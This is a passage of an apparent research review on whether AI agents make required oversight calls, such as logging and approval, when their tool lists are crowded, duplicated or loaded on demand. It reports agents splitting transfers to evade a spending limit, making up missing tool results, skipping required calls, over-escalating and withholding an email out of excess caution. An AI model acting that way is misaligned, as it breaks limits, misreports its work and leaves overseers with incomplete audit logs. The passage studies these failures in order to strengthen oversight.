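If an agent has both the official `log_action` and the vendor's `log_event`, its choice between them depends on its instructions. If they say only that it must log every refund, the experiments by Faghih and colleagues suggest that it might choose `log_event` because that tool comes first or because it is described as the best way to record anything. Those by Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that the preference would persist from one refund to the next, so the audit log could miss most of its entries instead of a random few. Similarity between the request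 and the description was the best predictor of choice in *BiasBusters*, which favours `log_action` because only its description mentions refunds. But that similarity and the other features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation, so it is hard to say which tool the agent would choose.

The retailer's instructions name `log_action`, but neither study gave its models an instruction like that. In the closest test, Li and colleagues offered five models two email tools that were identical except that one also accepted a `cc` address. When the request didn't mention copying anyone in, the models chose the first tool listed in 81–100% of trials. When it did, all five chose the tool with the `cc` field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. A clear requirement can therefore completely override the effect of position, but a confusing tool definition can make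 models less likely to follow it. When the researchers also renamed that tool's `to` argument as `recipient_id`, three of the models chose the tool in only 53–67% of the trials that required it.

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) is closer to the oversight case in another respect, because some of the tools were wrong choices. Anand and Chattaraj placed look-alikes among the real tools, such as a search tool that returned old data or a weather tool that covered only one city. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 sent 1% of its calls in a task to look-alikes, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2, 31% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The look-alikes that the six larger models chose most often were those whose descriptions exaggerated what they could do. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose `advanced_convert_units`,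 which was described as research-grade, over `convert_units`.

The result for Opus 4.8 shows that a strong model can nearly always tell the right tool from a plausible wrong one when the definitions contain enough information. Opus 4.8 also went on to call a correct tool in 82% of the few runs where it had called a look-alike, and GPT-4.1 did so in 34%. An agent that logged a refund with the wrong vendor would probably correct itself less often, because `log_event` would report success, whereas some of the look-alikes returned errors.

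An agent might also call both loggers, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did with identical tools. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of equivalent tools and, without telling them, changed which group worked. GPT-5.5 tended to keep calling the working group along with others, while weaker models often left it out. In a cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 used all five groups each turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. By analogy, an agent may be more likely to skip the audit log when a vendor's logger is described as an alternative to other logs than when it is described as an addition.

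### A trial with three messaging tools

In the controlled experiments, the models nearly always called a tool, and Wang's set-up required them to. A small trial with a refund agent shows that an agent with several similar tools may also call none of them. In a Chinese-language blog post, *Day 15｜工具越多，選錯越多*, the developer davimperiald (2026) used Claude Code to simulate a customer-service agent with four refund tools and three mock messaging tools. After the agent arranged a refund and an exchange, the customer asked it to email the details.

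The right tool was `send_email`. The agent also had `send_member_message`, which posts a message in the shop's app, and `create_email`, which only files a copy of an email in the customer's record. Each tool had a one-line description and took a subject and a body. The scaffold filled in the recipient, so the model could not see where a message would go.

The agent didn't use `send_email` in any of the five runs. In four, it sent nothing, explained that it couldn't be sure a message would reach the customer's inbox, and suggested taking a screenshot. In the fifth, it sent a message in the app and told the customer so. The developer then switched to on-demand loading of the tool definitions and rewrote the descriptions to state who would receive each message, whether it would actually be sent, and when to use the tool. With both changes, the agent used `send_email` in all five new runs. When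 the developer restored the original descriptions but kept on-demand loading, the agent again sent no email in five runs, which suggests that the new wording caused the change.

This case report covers one task, and the developer notes that five runs per setting show only the direction of an effect. The agent's caution was also reasonable, given how little information the tool definitions contained. But similar ambiguity could easily arise with oversight tools. A vendor's `create_approval` might send a manager a request for approval, or it might only file a record of an approval already given, just as `create_email` files a record of an email.

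If the agent could not tell which approval tool to use and held back the refund, the only harm would be a delay. If it could not choose between two logging tools and called neither, the customer would already have been paid and the refund would go unlogged. The agent in the trial at least told the customer that it had not sent the email. A refund customer who was told about a missing log entry would probably not pass the message on, because they have no interest in the audit log.

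The developer also kept the original descriptions and added one sentence to the agent's instructions, telling it to use `send_email` for emails to customers. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all four runs. A vaguer instruction may achieve much less. When Wang warned five models that some of the tools were commercial partners, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became noticeably less likely to choose the tools with sales language. The retailer's protocol is already specific, since it names `log_action`. But if two servers each offer a `log_action` tool, the protocol must also say which server to use, or the model will have to choose between the tools by their position and descriptions.

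## Experiments on long tool lists and on-demand loading

Besides a vendor's rival logger, the retailer's agent may have hundreds of tools unrelated to refunds. The retailer can put every definition in the model's context or load them on demand through a search. Either choice could leave actions unlogged, because the model might overlook `log_action` in a full list and might never see it with on-demand loading. Recent experiments suggest that capable models now handle length alone fairly well, but that searches often leave out tools a task needs. None of the experiments measured use of a logging tool specifically, so applying their results to oversight is again an inference.

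### Full lists in ComplexMCP

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, built a simulated computer with seven connected applications, including a shop, a messaging service, a flight booker and a stock-trading account. Eight more servers handle jobs such as arithmetic and unit conversion, which brings the agent's total to 315 tools. They wrote 47 tasks by hand. The requests never name a tool, and the hardest need more than 30 different tools and over 60 calls. Some calls fail at random, as they would on a bad network. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested argument names.)

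A program scores each run by comparing the stored data before and after. The completion rate is the fraction of required changes that the agent made correctly. The misbehaving rate is the number of other items it changed by mistake, divided by the number of required changes. A run succeeds only if the completion rate is 1 and the misbehaving rate is 0, so an agent that makes three of four required changes and also alters one other item scores 0.75 and 0.25 and fails. Like τ²-bench, this method scores results rather than procedure, so an agent that skipped an approval would not affect its scores unless the approval itself changed the stored data.

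With all the tool definitions in context (about 30,000 tokens), Gemini 3 Flash did best of the models tested, completing 55.31% of tasks on average over three runs. Claude Opus 4 completed 41.84%. Three human volunteers who used the same tools through a terminal completed 93.61%.

To measure how much of the shortfall came from list length, Li, Yang and colleagues tested four models with distractor tools ranging from none to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined markedly once the list passed 300 tools, but the two stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, largely maintained their performance. All four models are now old. The full set also includes tools that a model has little reason to use in a shopping task, such as those for balancing chemical equations and computing hashes, so the test probably measures the effect of length more than that of similarity between tools.

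The stronger models still failed about half the tasks, often because they skipped a check. For example, an agent would add an item to the shopping cart and pay without checking what was already in it, and so buy a banana that the user had not requested. The tool list included a tool for inspecting the cart, but the model seems to have assumed that the cart was empty, so it is unclear whether a shorter list would have helped.

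### Results when the agent has to search

Li, Yang and colleagues then tried two kinds of on-demand loading. In the first, the software searched once, using the user's request as the query, and gave the model the 30 or 60 closest tools. In the second, the model started with a single tool, `retrieve_tools`, and could search as often as it liked in its own words. Both did worse than the full list:

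| Tools available to the model | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, completion | Claude Opus 4, success | Claude Opus 4, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 55.31% | 85.79% | 41.84% | 75.48% |
| 30 tools from one search | 13.47% | 22.23% | 11.34% | 21.74% |
| 60 tools from one search | 27.65% | 41.96% | 24.82% | 41.34% |
| Repeated searches | 36.88% | 70.89% | 25.52% | 54.40% |

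Repeated searches helped Gemini a good deal. For Opus 4, they raised the completion rate by 13 points compared with the 60-tool list but barely changed the success rate, so the agent got further through its tasks but still usually missed something. With only 30 tools, Gemini made 6.45 failed calls per task, compared with 0.68 with the full list. The search used a small, general-purpose model to compare texts, and a better one would probably have narrowed the gap.

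Newer models have the same difficulty. Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026), in *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, tested GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash with a pool of 1,897 tools. Some of the tasks came from *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of retail problems that require the agent to work out unstated steps. The three models solved 76%, 100% and 100% of a sample of 75 tasks when given only the tools they needed, but none of them solved any when given the 50 tools that one search returned. When the search returned 500 tools, they solved 19–31%. When they could search as they worked, using an existing method called MCP-Zero, they solved 19–37%.

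The loss was much smaller on a second benchmark, MCP-Atlas, whose tasks typically take three to six calls. The models scored 66–78% with only the necessary tools, 48–64% with 50 tools from one search and 60–79% with repeated searches. On-demand loading is therefore not always harmful. Mazhar and colleagues ran no test with all 1,897 tools in view, so their results show that searches miss tools but not that the models would have done better with a full list.

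### Why searches miss tools

Li, Yang and colleagues think the likely cause is that tools depend on one another. Sending a message in their simulation can require the agent to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the recipient. A user who asks to send a message doesn't mention these steps, so a search based on the request finds the sending tool but ranks the others low, because their descriptions have little in common with the request. A model given the full list could see that those tools exist. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

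A run from Mazhar and colleagues illustrates the same problem with a refund. A colleague in after-sales gives the agent a shipment number and a customer's name and asks when the refund was completed. The agent must trace the shipment to the order, then to the return request, the internal review, the finance department's refund record and finally the completion time. Each step supplies an identifier for the next. The request mentions a shipment and a refund but no internal review, so the tool for that step is hard to find from the request alone. The 50-tool search did not return a complete set of tools for any PlanBench-XL task, which explains the zeros.

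*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Zhang used 345 requests from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 456 tools. Experts had labelled which tools depend on which. Zhang then checked whether the first 16 results of each search method included every tool the request needed. Simple searches by keyword or meaning found every needed tool for at most 6.4% of requests. Having a language model browse the catalogue app by app raised this to 30.1%, but took about five minutes per request.

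Zhang attributes 162 of the browsing method's 241 incomplete searches mainly to a missed prerequisite, meaning that the method found a tool but not the one that supplies its input. That fits the account in *ComplexMCP*. The simple searches, however, mostly missed the tool that carried out the request itself. One of them was incomplete for 338 requests and missed such a tool in 284 of those. Zhang's rule also put searches that missed both kinds of tool in this group, so many of the 284 may have missed prerequisites as well. Still, *ComplexMCP* used simple searches, so some of the damage there may have come from poor search.

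The agent usually failed when even one required tool was missing. Zhang ran it on 60 AppWorld tasks, each with 16 tools chosen by a search method trained on similar requests. It succeeded in all 21 tasks where those tools included every one it needed, and in 2 of the other 39. When Zhang gave it all the required tools for those 39, it succeeded in 26, so the tasks' difficulty explains only part of the failures.

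Better ranking does not help if the agent never searches for the tool. Arcade, a company that sells on-demand tool loading, examined this in its own product in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026). The agent's first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions. In the other 23 sessions, the first search missed a total of 24 required tools, and the researchers attribute only one of these misses to ranking. Thirteen of the tools never appeared in any search, and 10 appeared later, when the agent asked about a part of the task it had first left out. Arcade has an interest in blaming the agent instead of its search engine, but the explanation is plausible. It matters for oversight tools because logging is an easy part of a task to leave out.

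### Whether a search would find `log_action`

Suppose the retailer's software searches for tools once, using the customer's message about a broken mug and €38. The search should find `issue_refund`. It might also find `log_action`, because that tool's description mentions refunds, but not if the catalogue has dozens of other tools for looking up, calculating and reporting refunds. The search would be even less likely to find a general audit tool described as "Record an action for compliance", because nothing in the customer's message resembles that description.

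A model that writes its own searches has read the protocol, so unlike a search based on the customer's message, it can look for `log_action` by name. But it has to remember to do so after the refund has gone through. A full list shows the model the tool's definition at every step, including the instruction to call it after every refund. With on-demand loading, the only reminder is the sentence in the agent's instructions.

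An agent can also recover more easily from missing an ordinary prerequisite. In one *ComplexMCP* run, Gemini 3 Flash had to sell three shareholdings, and each sale required the user to enter a trading password. Three times the model tried to sell without requesting the password, received an error with an instruction to request it, and then complied. It requested the password before attempting its next trade. This step is quite similar to an approval, and the agent completed it because the server blocked trades without it. If `issue_refund` could not run without an approval number, a model that had not loaded `request_approval` would learn from the error what to search for. The retailer's set-up has no such check for either approval or logging.

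A search method also could not find the logging tool by working backwards from missing inputs, the way an agent can find the tools in the refund chain. `issue_refund` needs an order number and an amount, and no oversight tool supplies either. The only such link between the oversight tools is that `log_action` needs an approval number from `request_approval`. An agent that had found the logging tool might therefore find the approval tool, but it would probably have issued the refund by then.

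Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment that runs the refund agent several hundred times under the same protocol. Some runs would load the full tool list, some would search once using the customer's message, and the rest would search repeatedly. The researchers would record separately whether `log_action` ever entered the model's context and whether the model called it. If the searches cause the omissions, most omissions should come from runs in which the definition never appeared, and adding it to the search results by hand should restore the calls. If the model skips the call about as often when the definition is in its context, the cause is something else. Another set of runs, in which each refund fails until the agent has logged the previous one, would show how much the missing error message matters.

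The same experiment could include a version in which the agent searches for ordinary tools but the oversight tools are always loaded, which should remove this cause of omission.

### Evidence that shorter lists help

On-demand loading became popular because older models got worse as tool lists grew. RAG-MCP, Gan and Sun's 2025 method, searches for relevant tools before the model chooses, and its tests covered pools of up to 11,100 tools. In *HumanMCP* (2026), going from 10 tools to 100 lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 98.4% to 88.2%, and two other small models lost about as much. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) reports only a slight decline for the larger models DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-235B.

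*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) makes a stronger case for searching first. On one benchmark, a model given the full list chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools but 78.2% of the time from 640, which was worse than every method that searched first. With tools from the cloud provider Alibaba, the full list no longer fitted in the model's context at 752 tools. A method that combined two kinds of search reached 81.6% with 3,616 tools, compared with 72.1% for RAG-MCP. These figures measure whether the model picked one known target tool, but a refund under the protocol needs three tools.

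*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with either the top five search results or a list whose length varied with the request and averaged 2.2 tools. When the right tool was in the list, the model chose it 87.1% of the time from five tools and 93.1% of the time from the shorter lists. Part of that difference arises because the shorter lists left out the right tool for some of the harder requests, which were then left out of the comparison. Over all requests, the model chose the right tool slightly more often with five tools (73.3% against 71.7%), because the right tool was in the list more often. The model had to choose exactly one tool each time, so the experiment could not show whether it would sometimes call no tool.

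For stronger models, length on its own now appears to be a modest problem. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, added up to 1,500 tools to an agent's list and used a language model to exclude any that overlapped with the task. They compared four gateways that show the model everything with three that make it search:

| Model and loading method | No added tools | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
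|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full list | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, on demand | 85.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1, full list | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1, on demand | 47.5% | 41.1% | 42.9% | 42.0% |

GPT-5.4's success rate did not fall with 500 unrelated tools and fell about four points with 1,500. With 1,500 tools, on-demand loading did only 2.3 points better than the full list, and each figure comes from a single run. The long list hurt the weaker GPT-5.1's results more, but GPT-5.1 did far worse still when it had to search for tools. With one gateway its success rate fell to 23.3%, because it called tools that did not exist instead of following the search steps. A different scaffold raised GPT-5.1's on-demand average from 47.5% to 71.8% before any tools were added. A retailer therefore can't judge on-demand loading apart from the model and scaffold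 it will use.

Saving tokens is a clearer reason to search. With 1,500 added tools, GPT-5.4 used 233,300 tokens per turn with the full list and 12,600 with on-demand loading. Partee and colleagues also found savings with only 100 tools, and the agents completed about as many sessions either way. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 276 of 327 sessions with on-demand loading and 273 with the full list, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed 74 and 76 of 81. Those sessions involved business software such as email and customer records, and the agent could usually find what it needed in one search. This is probably closer to the retailer's situation than the long chains in PlanBench-XL, though these completion checks could also fail to detect a missing log entry.

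When a catalogue is very large, an agent given the full list may still not see every tool. In a test described in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026), the software cut the prompt to fit and dropped 4,023 of 7,278 tools. If the retailer's software did the same, it could drop `log_action` because of its place in the list, and the retailer might still believe that its agent could see every tool.

### Length and similarity compared

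A long list of unrelated tools and a short list with a duplicate are different problems, and a simple model of choice shows how different. Suppose that the model gives each tool a score *s* for how well it fits and chooses tool *i* with the following probability, known as a softmax:

P(i) = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ

In an invented example, the right tool scores 4 and nine distractors score 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the agent chooses the right tool with probability 54.6 / (54.6 + 9), or 0.86. If a duplicate that also scores 4 replaces one distractor, the probability falls to 54.6 / (54.6 + 54.6 + 8), or 0.47. Each unrelated tool adds only 1 to the denominator, so about 54 of them would have to be added to the original list to lower the probability as much.

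Making the model better at telling relevant tools from irrelevant ones solves the problem of unrelated tools, but not that of equally relevant ones. If the right tool scores 12 instead of 4, the agent picks it from among 1,500 unrelated tools with probability 0.99. If one of those tools also scores 12, the probability drops to 0.50. This may be roughly what has happened as models have improved. GPT-5.4 was hardly affected by 500 unrelated tools, but the newer models in the experiments on identical tools still chose based on the order of the list.

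Searching also does little about duplicates. If the retailer's search reduces the ten tools in the example to the two that score 4, the chance of choosing the right one rises only from 0.47 to 0.50. A search picks tools that resemble the query, so it tends to discard the harmless distractors and keep the confusing ones. In the catalogue that Repantis and colleagues used, the candidates for a triangle's area include `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`. A search for a way to record a refund would likewise tend to return both `log_action` and the vendor's `log_event`.

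Current models vary in how well they handle misleading alternatives when the tools they need are also on the list. Mazhar and colleagues gave three models every tool that a PlanBench-XL task needed, about 13 on average, and then added some 40 faulty or misleading variants of those tools. GPT-6 Luna's success fell from 76% to 48%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 100% to 96% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 100% to 92%. It took 1,500 unrelated tools to lower GPT-5.4's score by four points. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but like the softmax example it suggests that a few similar tools can do as much harm as many unrelated ones. Gemini and GLM also did better than they would have by choosing at random between duplicates, presumably because they could try a faulty tool, see the result and switch to another. An agent that called `log_event` would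 not get a result that told it to switch.

The softmax example assumes that the agent will choose some tool, which is reasonable for issuing a refund but less so for recording one. After the refund, the agent can simply answer the customer and stop. If stopping scores as high as `log_action`, it halves the chance of a log entry, as a duplicate tool would, and neither a shorter list nor a better search would change that.

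## Tests of whether agents make the calls a procedure requires

A tester has to check an agent's calls to find out how often it stops before calling `log_action`, because the refund goes through either way. A few benchmarks now compare an agent's calls with a written procedure. In the most detailed one, small models broke procedures mostly by leaving out required calls, whether the tool list was short or long. But no benchmark seems to test whether a crowded tool list makes an agent more likely to skip a logging or approval call.

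### Turning a manual into checks

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a procedural manual into tests. The software splits the manual into passages and links those that refer to one another. From a few related passages, GPT-5.4 writes a scenario and a list of checks, which state which calls the agent must make, which it must not make and what order they must come in. Because these checks can be wrong, GPT-5.4 also writes a separate set of rules for the same passages, stating when each tool may run and what it changes. Z3, a program that looks for ways to satisfy logical formulas, then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls that pass the checks but break the rules. It also searches for sequences that obey the rules but fail a single check, since that check may be too strict. A language model tries to repair any disagreements.

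One example uses a procurement manual that tells staff to supply hardware from stock when they can. An employee asks for a monitor, and the warehouse has one. The agent must call `check_inventory` and then `assign_warehouse_picker`, and it must not call `create_purchase_order`. An early version of the checks required the first two calls but left out their order. Z3 found that an agent could assign the picker first, check the inventory afterwards and still pass, although the rules allowed a picker only after an inventory check. The software therefore added the check `precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)`, which amounts to this formula:

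∃ i < j : tᵢ = check_inventory ∧ tⱼ = assign_warehouse_picker

Here tᵢ is the tool that the agent calls at step *i*, so the formula requires an inventory check at some step before a picker assignment. The reversed sequence now fails. An agent that assigns the picker without ever checking the inventory fails twice, once for omitting the call and once for not following the required sequence.

A tester could write the refund protocol in the same notation but would have to choose the operator carefully. The check `after(log_action, issue_refund)` requires any log entry to come after a refund, so a run with no log entry would pass. The check `follows(log_action, issue_refund)` requires both calls, with the log entry after the refund. But one matching pair satisfies it, so an agent that made two refunds and logged only one would pass unless the tester wrote a separate check for each order number.

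### Which calls the agents left out

Anand and colleagues generated 703 scenarios and kept the 285 that passed validation and a manual review. These cover six domains: office procurement and travel, airline cabin safety, a doctor's job in a video game, and customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Six fairly small models attempted each scenario five times, for a total of 8,550 runs. The models were Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.6 36B, Gemma 4 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

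The runs produced 10,895 failed checks:

| Reason for the failure | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| Agent never made the call that anchors an ordering rule | 2,006 | 18% |
| Agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| Agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| Agent satisfied none of several permitted alternatives | 105 | 1% |

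Missing calls account for about 76% of the failures, and calls made in the wrong order account for very few. The pattern held in every domain and for every model, and required calls that the agent never made caused between 49% and 71% of failures.

These are shares of failed checks, so they do not give the chance that an agent will skip a given call. The average number of checks per task suggests that the 8,550 runs involved somewhat under 40,000 checks, of which a little over a quarter failed. The 58% also overstates omission, because a call with the wrong arguments counts as a missing call. One omission can also cause several checks to fail. In a cabin-safety task, a passenger refuses to stow a bag and shouts at a flight attendant. The agent must classify the misconduct, notify the pilot, try to calm the passenger and file a report. If it does everything except file the report, it fails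 three of the nine checks, because two ordering rules also involve the report.

Most of the calls that agents missed were lookups, led by `get_item_details` (615), `check_inventory` (449), `get_order_details` (357) and `get_flight_status` (306). One retail task was to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. In all five runs, Qwen3.6 made six lookups, found that the order was closed and left it alone. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 looked up the order and immediately changed it in all five of their runs. Skipping a lookup in this way resembles skipping `request_approval`, because in both cases the agent acts before it has what the procedure requires. It is less like skipping `log_action`, because a lookup can change what the agent does next, so a capable model has a reason to make it even without a rule.

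The exception among the most-missed tools is `process_hazard_report`, from the cabin-safety domain, which accounts for 227 failures. This count is the closest these results come to an omission rate for a reporting tool, but it can't be turned into a rate without the number of runs that required the call. In sample scenarios that the researchers drew from the hazard-reporting pages, a crew member asks the agent to file the report. A call to `log_action`, which the user never mentions, is probably easier to neglect.

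Agents also handed customers over to humans when the policy expected them to handle the request themselves. In the three customer-service domains, `transfer_to_human_agents` was the forbidden call they made most often, with 224 failures. A handover gets the agent out of a difficult task and a log entry does not, so a model that escalates too often could easily also log too rarely.

### Procedures with few tools and with many

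If longer tool lists made agents skip more calls, the cabin-safety domain, with 148 tools, should have been the hardest. For two of the small models it was the easiest of these four:

| Domain | Tools | Required arguments per tool | Checks per task | Qwen3 8B, runs passed | Gemma 4 8B, runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin safety | 148 | 1.07 | 2.82 | 54.9% | 56.2% |
| Telecoms | 13 | 1.77 | 2.75 | 40.0% | 53.5% |
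| Airline | 14 | 2.57 | 4.38 | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| Retail | 16 | 2.44 | 4.79 | 28.1% | 28.8% |

The percentages for cabin safety fit a total of 63 tasks, but the paper elsewhere lists 43 for that domain. If the correct scores are the ones that fit 43 tasks, 53.5% and 57.7%, the comparison still holds.

Anand and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the customer-service domains to tools that take more arguments. This is plausible, especially because a wrong argument counts as a missing call. The retail and airline tasks also have more checks, and a run passes only if it satisfies all of them. Telecoms is the fairest comparison with cabin safety, because the two have nearly the same number of checks per task. Telecoms has 13 tools and cabin safety has 148, but this difference had no consistent effect. Qwen3 and Gemma did worse in telecoms, while GPT-OSS did better, passing 48.4% of telecoms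 runs and 41.3% of cabin-safety runs.

The comparison is still a weak test of crowding. The domains differ in their manuals, tasks and tools, and the researchers never varied the number of tools within one domain. The cabin-safety tools also tend to have long, specific names that are hard to confuse, such as `notify_pic_of_unruly_passenger`. One result also conflicts with the overall pattern. In 21% of its cabin-safety failures, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in text without calling any tool, which no other model did at a comparable rate in any domain. The researchers suspect that the manual's length caused this, but the number of tools could be responsible instead.

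*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tools while keeping the procedure the same. The benchmark has 2,411 tasks based on standard operating procedures written by industry experts. Its current version tests oversized registries using a procedure for annotating driving videos, which needs six tools. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 37% of tasks with only those six tools, and in 20.8% with 20 distractor tools added. If the researchers ran all 168 tasks for that procedure each time, the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

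Many of the distractors did nearly the same job as the tools the agent needed, such as detecting objects by a different method. This may explain why 20 of them caused so many extra failures when hundreds of mostly unrelated tools in *ComplexMCP* hardly affected the stronger models. The agent also had at most 15 rounds to finish, so wrong calls could have used up rounds it needed. The result covers only one procedure and one model, which is no longer current. Nandi and colleagues scored the agent's final output, so they do not report whether the extra failures came from skipped calls, wrong calls or something else.

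In the other procedures, the number of tools alone predicted little about success. With the same type of agent, Claude 4 Opus succeeded in 94% of video-classification tasks, which come with 25 tools, but in 27% of content-moderation tasks, which come with four.

The first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) counted required calls only for its content-moderation procedure. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet called all four required tools in 66.9% of tasks, with no distractor tools present. It sometimes made up missing results, such as a user's trust score between 0 and 100 when the tool that calculates it failed. For video classification, where each task needed five of the 25 available tools, the researchers counted unwanted calls instead and found at least one in every run. They don't report how often the agent made all the required calls in that procedure, so comparing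 the two can't show whether a longer tool list led to more omissions.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, report violation rates of up to 85% when models have tools. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B requests to transfer money, under a policy that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums to get around the limit. Each model received 250 prompts in each of three set-ups, for a total of 1,500 scenarios. In one set-up, the model could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and the software let forbidden transfers through in one and blocked them in the other.

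In text, Llama complied perfectly, but Mistral broke the rules in 18% of its replies to two kinds of prompt and in 2% of its replies to a third, although the abstract states that both models complied perfectly. With tools, Llama made or attempted a forbidden transfer for 85% of the ambiguous prompts, which presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, and for 63% of the plain requests. Mistral did so for 76% of the ambiguous prompts and none of the plain requests. In the paper's example, one of the models (the paper does not specify which) is asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. It refuses in text. With the tool, it sends two payments of $1,000 when the software permits violations and tries to send the full $2,000 when the software blocks them. This difference is odd because the prompts were identical and the researchers had turned off random sampling, so the first call should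 have been the same both times.

The experiment compares having tools with having none. Both tool set-ups offered the same two tools, so it supports no conclusion about crowding. It also counts forbidden actions, not omissions. The second tool was for writing log files, so the experiment's records may show how often the models used it, but Yu and colleagues do not report this.

Newer models show a similar gap between judging an action and carrying it out properly. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to gather evidence before acting. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for instance, an agent had to confirm that the charge was a duplicate, even if the refund would have been correct anyway. When asked only whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, Claude Opus 5 answered correctly in 97.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 in 96.5%. When they had to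 investigate and then take a single action themselves, they succeeded in 60.3% and 52.7% of cases, respectively. Many failures came from acting before the evidence was complete. Once an agent had the evidence, it usually carried out the action correctly.

These results make it less likely that the omissions in *MANTRA* were only a weakness of small models. But the agents in this test had to work out for themselves what evidence they needed, whereas the retailer's protocol names both of its oversight tools, which should make omissions less frequent. Lin and colleagues did not vary the number of tools either, but they did vary the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 61.1% of the single-action cases in one scaffold and 49.6% in another.

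### How small omission rates add up

A strong model with a clear protocol might skip only a few log entries. Suppose the refund agent logs each action with probability 0.98 and every action is independent of the others. The chance that the log is complete after 50 actions is then:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So 64% of such runs would have at least one entry missing, even though the average run is missing only one. If the agent logged each action with probability 0.99, 61% of the logs would be complete. The probability would have to be about 0.999, or one omission per thousand actions, for 95% of the logs to be complete.

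Independence is a strong assumption, though, and the answer depends heavily on it. In every row of the following table, the agent logs 98% of its actions and a run has 50 of them:

| How the omissions fall | Runs with a complete log | Average entries missing from an incomplete log |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run | 0% | 1 |
| Independently | 36% | 1.6 |
| In streaks: after a miss, the agent has an even chance of logging the next action | 59% | 2.5 |
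| In one run in ten, where the agent logs 80% of actions | 90% | 10 |
| In one run in fifty, where the agent logs nothing | 98% | 50 |

The streaks row comes from 0.98 × 0.9898⁴⁹. The agent has a 0.98 chance of logging the first action and a 0.9898 chance of logging an action if it logged the one before, which keeps the overall rate at 98%. Streaks are plausible because the model rereads its earlier steps and, after seeing a refund it did not log, may repeat the omission. The last row could result from misrouting like Cursor's.

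With an average of 98%, the share of logs that are complete can therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly all. When omissions cluster in a few runs, more logs are complete, but the incomplete ones are missing more entries and are harder to find. An auditor who compares the logs of ten runs with the payment system's records is almost certain to find an omission if omissions are independent, but has only an 18% chance if they all fall in one run in fifty.

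Repeated runs of the same task suggest that failures cluster. In the telecoms domain of *MANTRA*, GPT-5.4 mini passed 56.8% of its runs. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, the model would have passed all five attempts at about 6% of the tasks and at least one at 98%. The actual figures were 45.2% and 71.0%, so the model nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others. These results are for whole tasks, not successive log entries, but they suggest that an agent might log ordinary refunds reliably and keep missing a particular kind. If one refund in ten involved an exchange, and the agent missed a fifth of those but logged all other refunds, it would still log 98% overall, but every missing entry would involve an exchange.

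### The missing experiment

No published study appears to both vary how crowded an agent's tool environment is and count the agent's calls to a logging, approval or reporting tool. *MANTRA* includes reporting calls but does not vary the number of tools independently, and *SOP-Bench* varies the number but scores only final outputs. In related work, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenAgentSafety* that giving agents a web browser can lead to more unsafe behaviour by overloading their context. However, a browser fills the context with web pages rather than tool definitions, and the study counted unsafe actions rather than missing calls.

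The refund agent would suit such an experiment. Its instructions would name `request_approval` and `log_action`, and every tool definition would stay in its context, so it could not omit a call because a tool search had failed. Researchers would separately vary the number of unrelated tools (none, 50 or 500) and whether the list also contained lookalikes such as `log_event` and `create_approval`, which gives six conditions. In a seventh, the agent would have the short list plus ordinary text as long as 500 tool definitions, to show whether any effect comes from the tools or just from a longer context. Researchers would shuffle the list before each run, because models tend to choose tools in certain positions.

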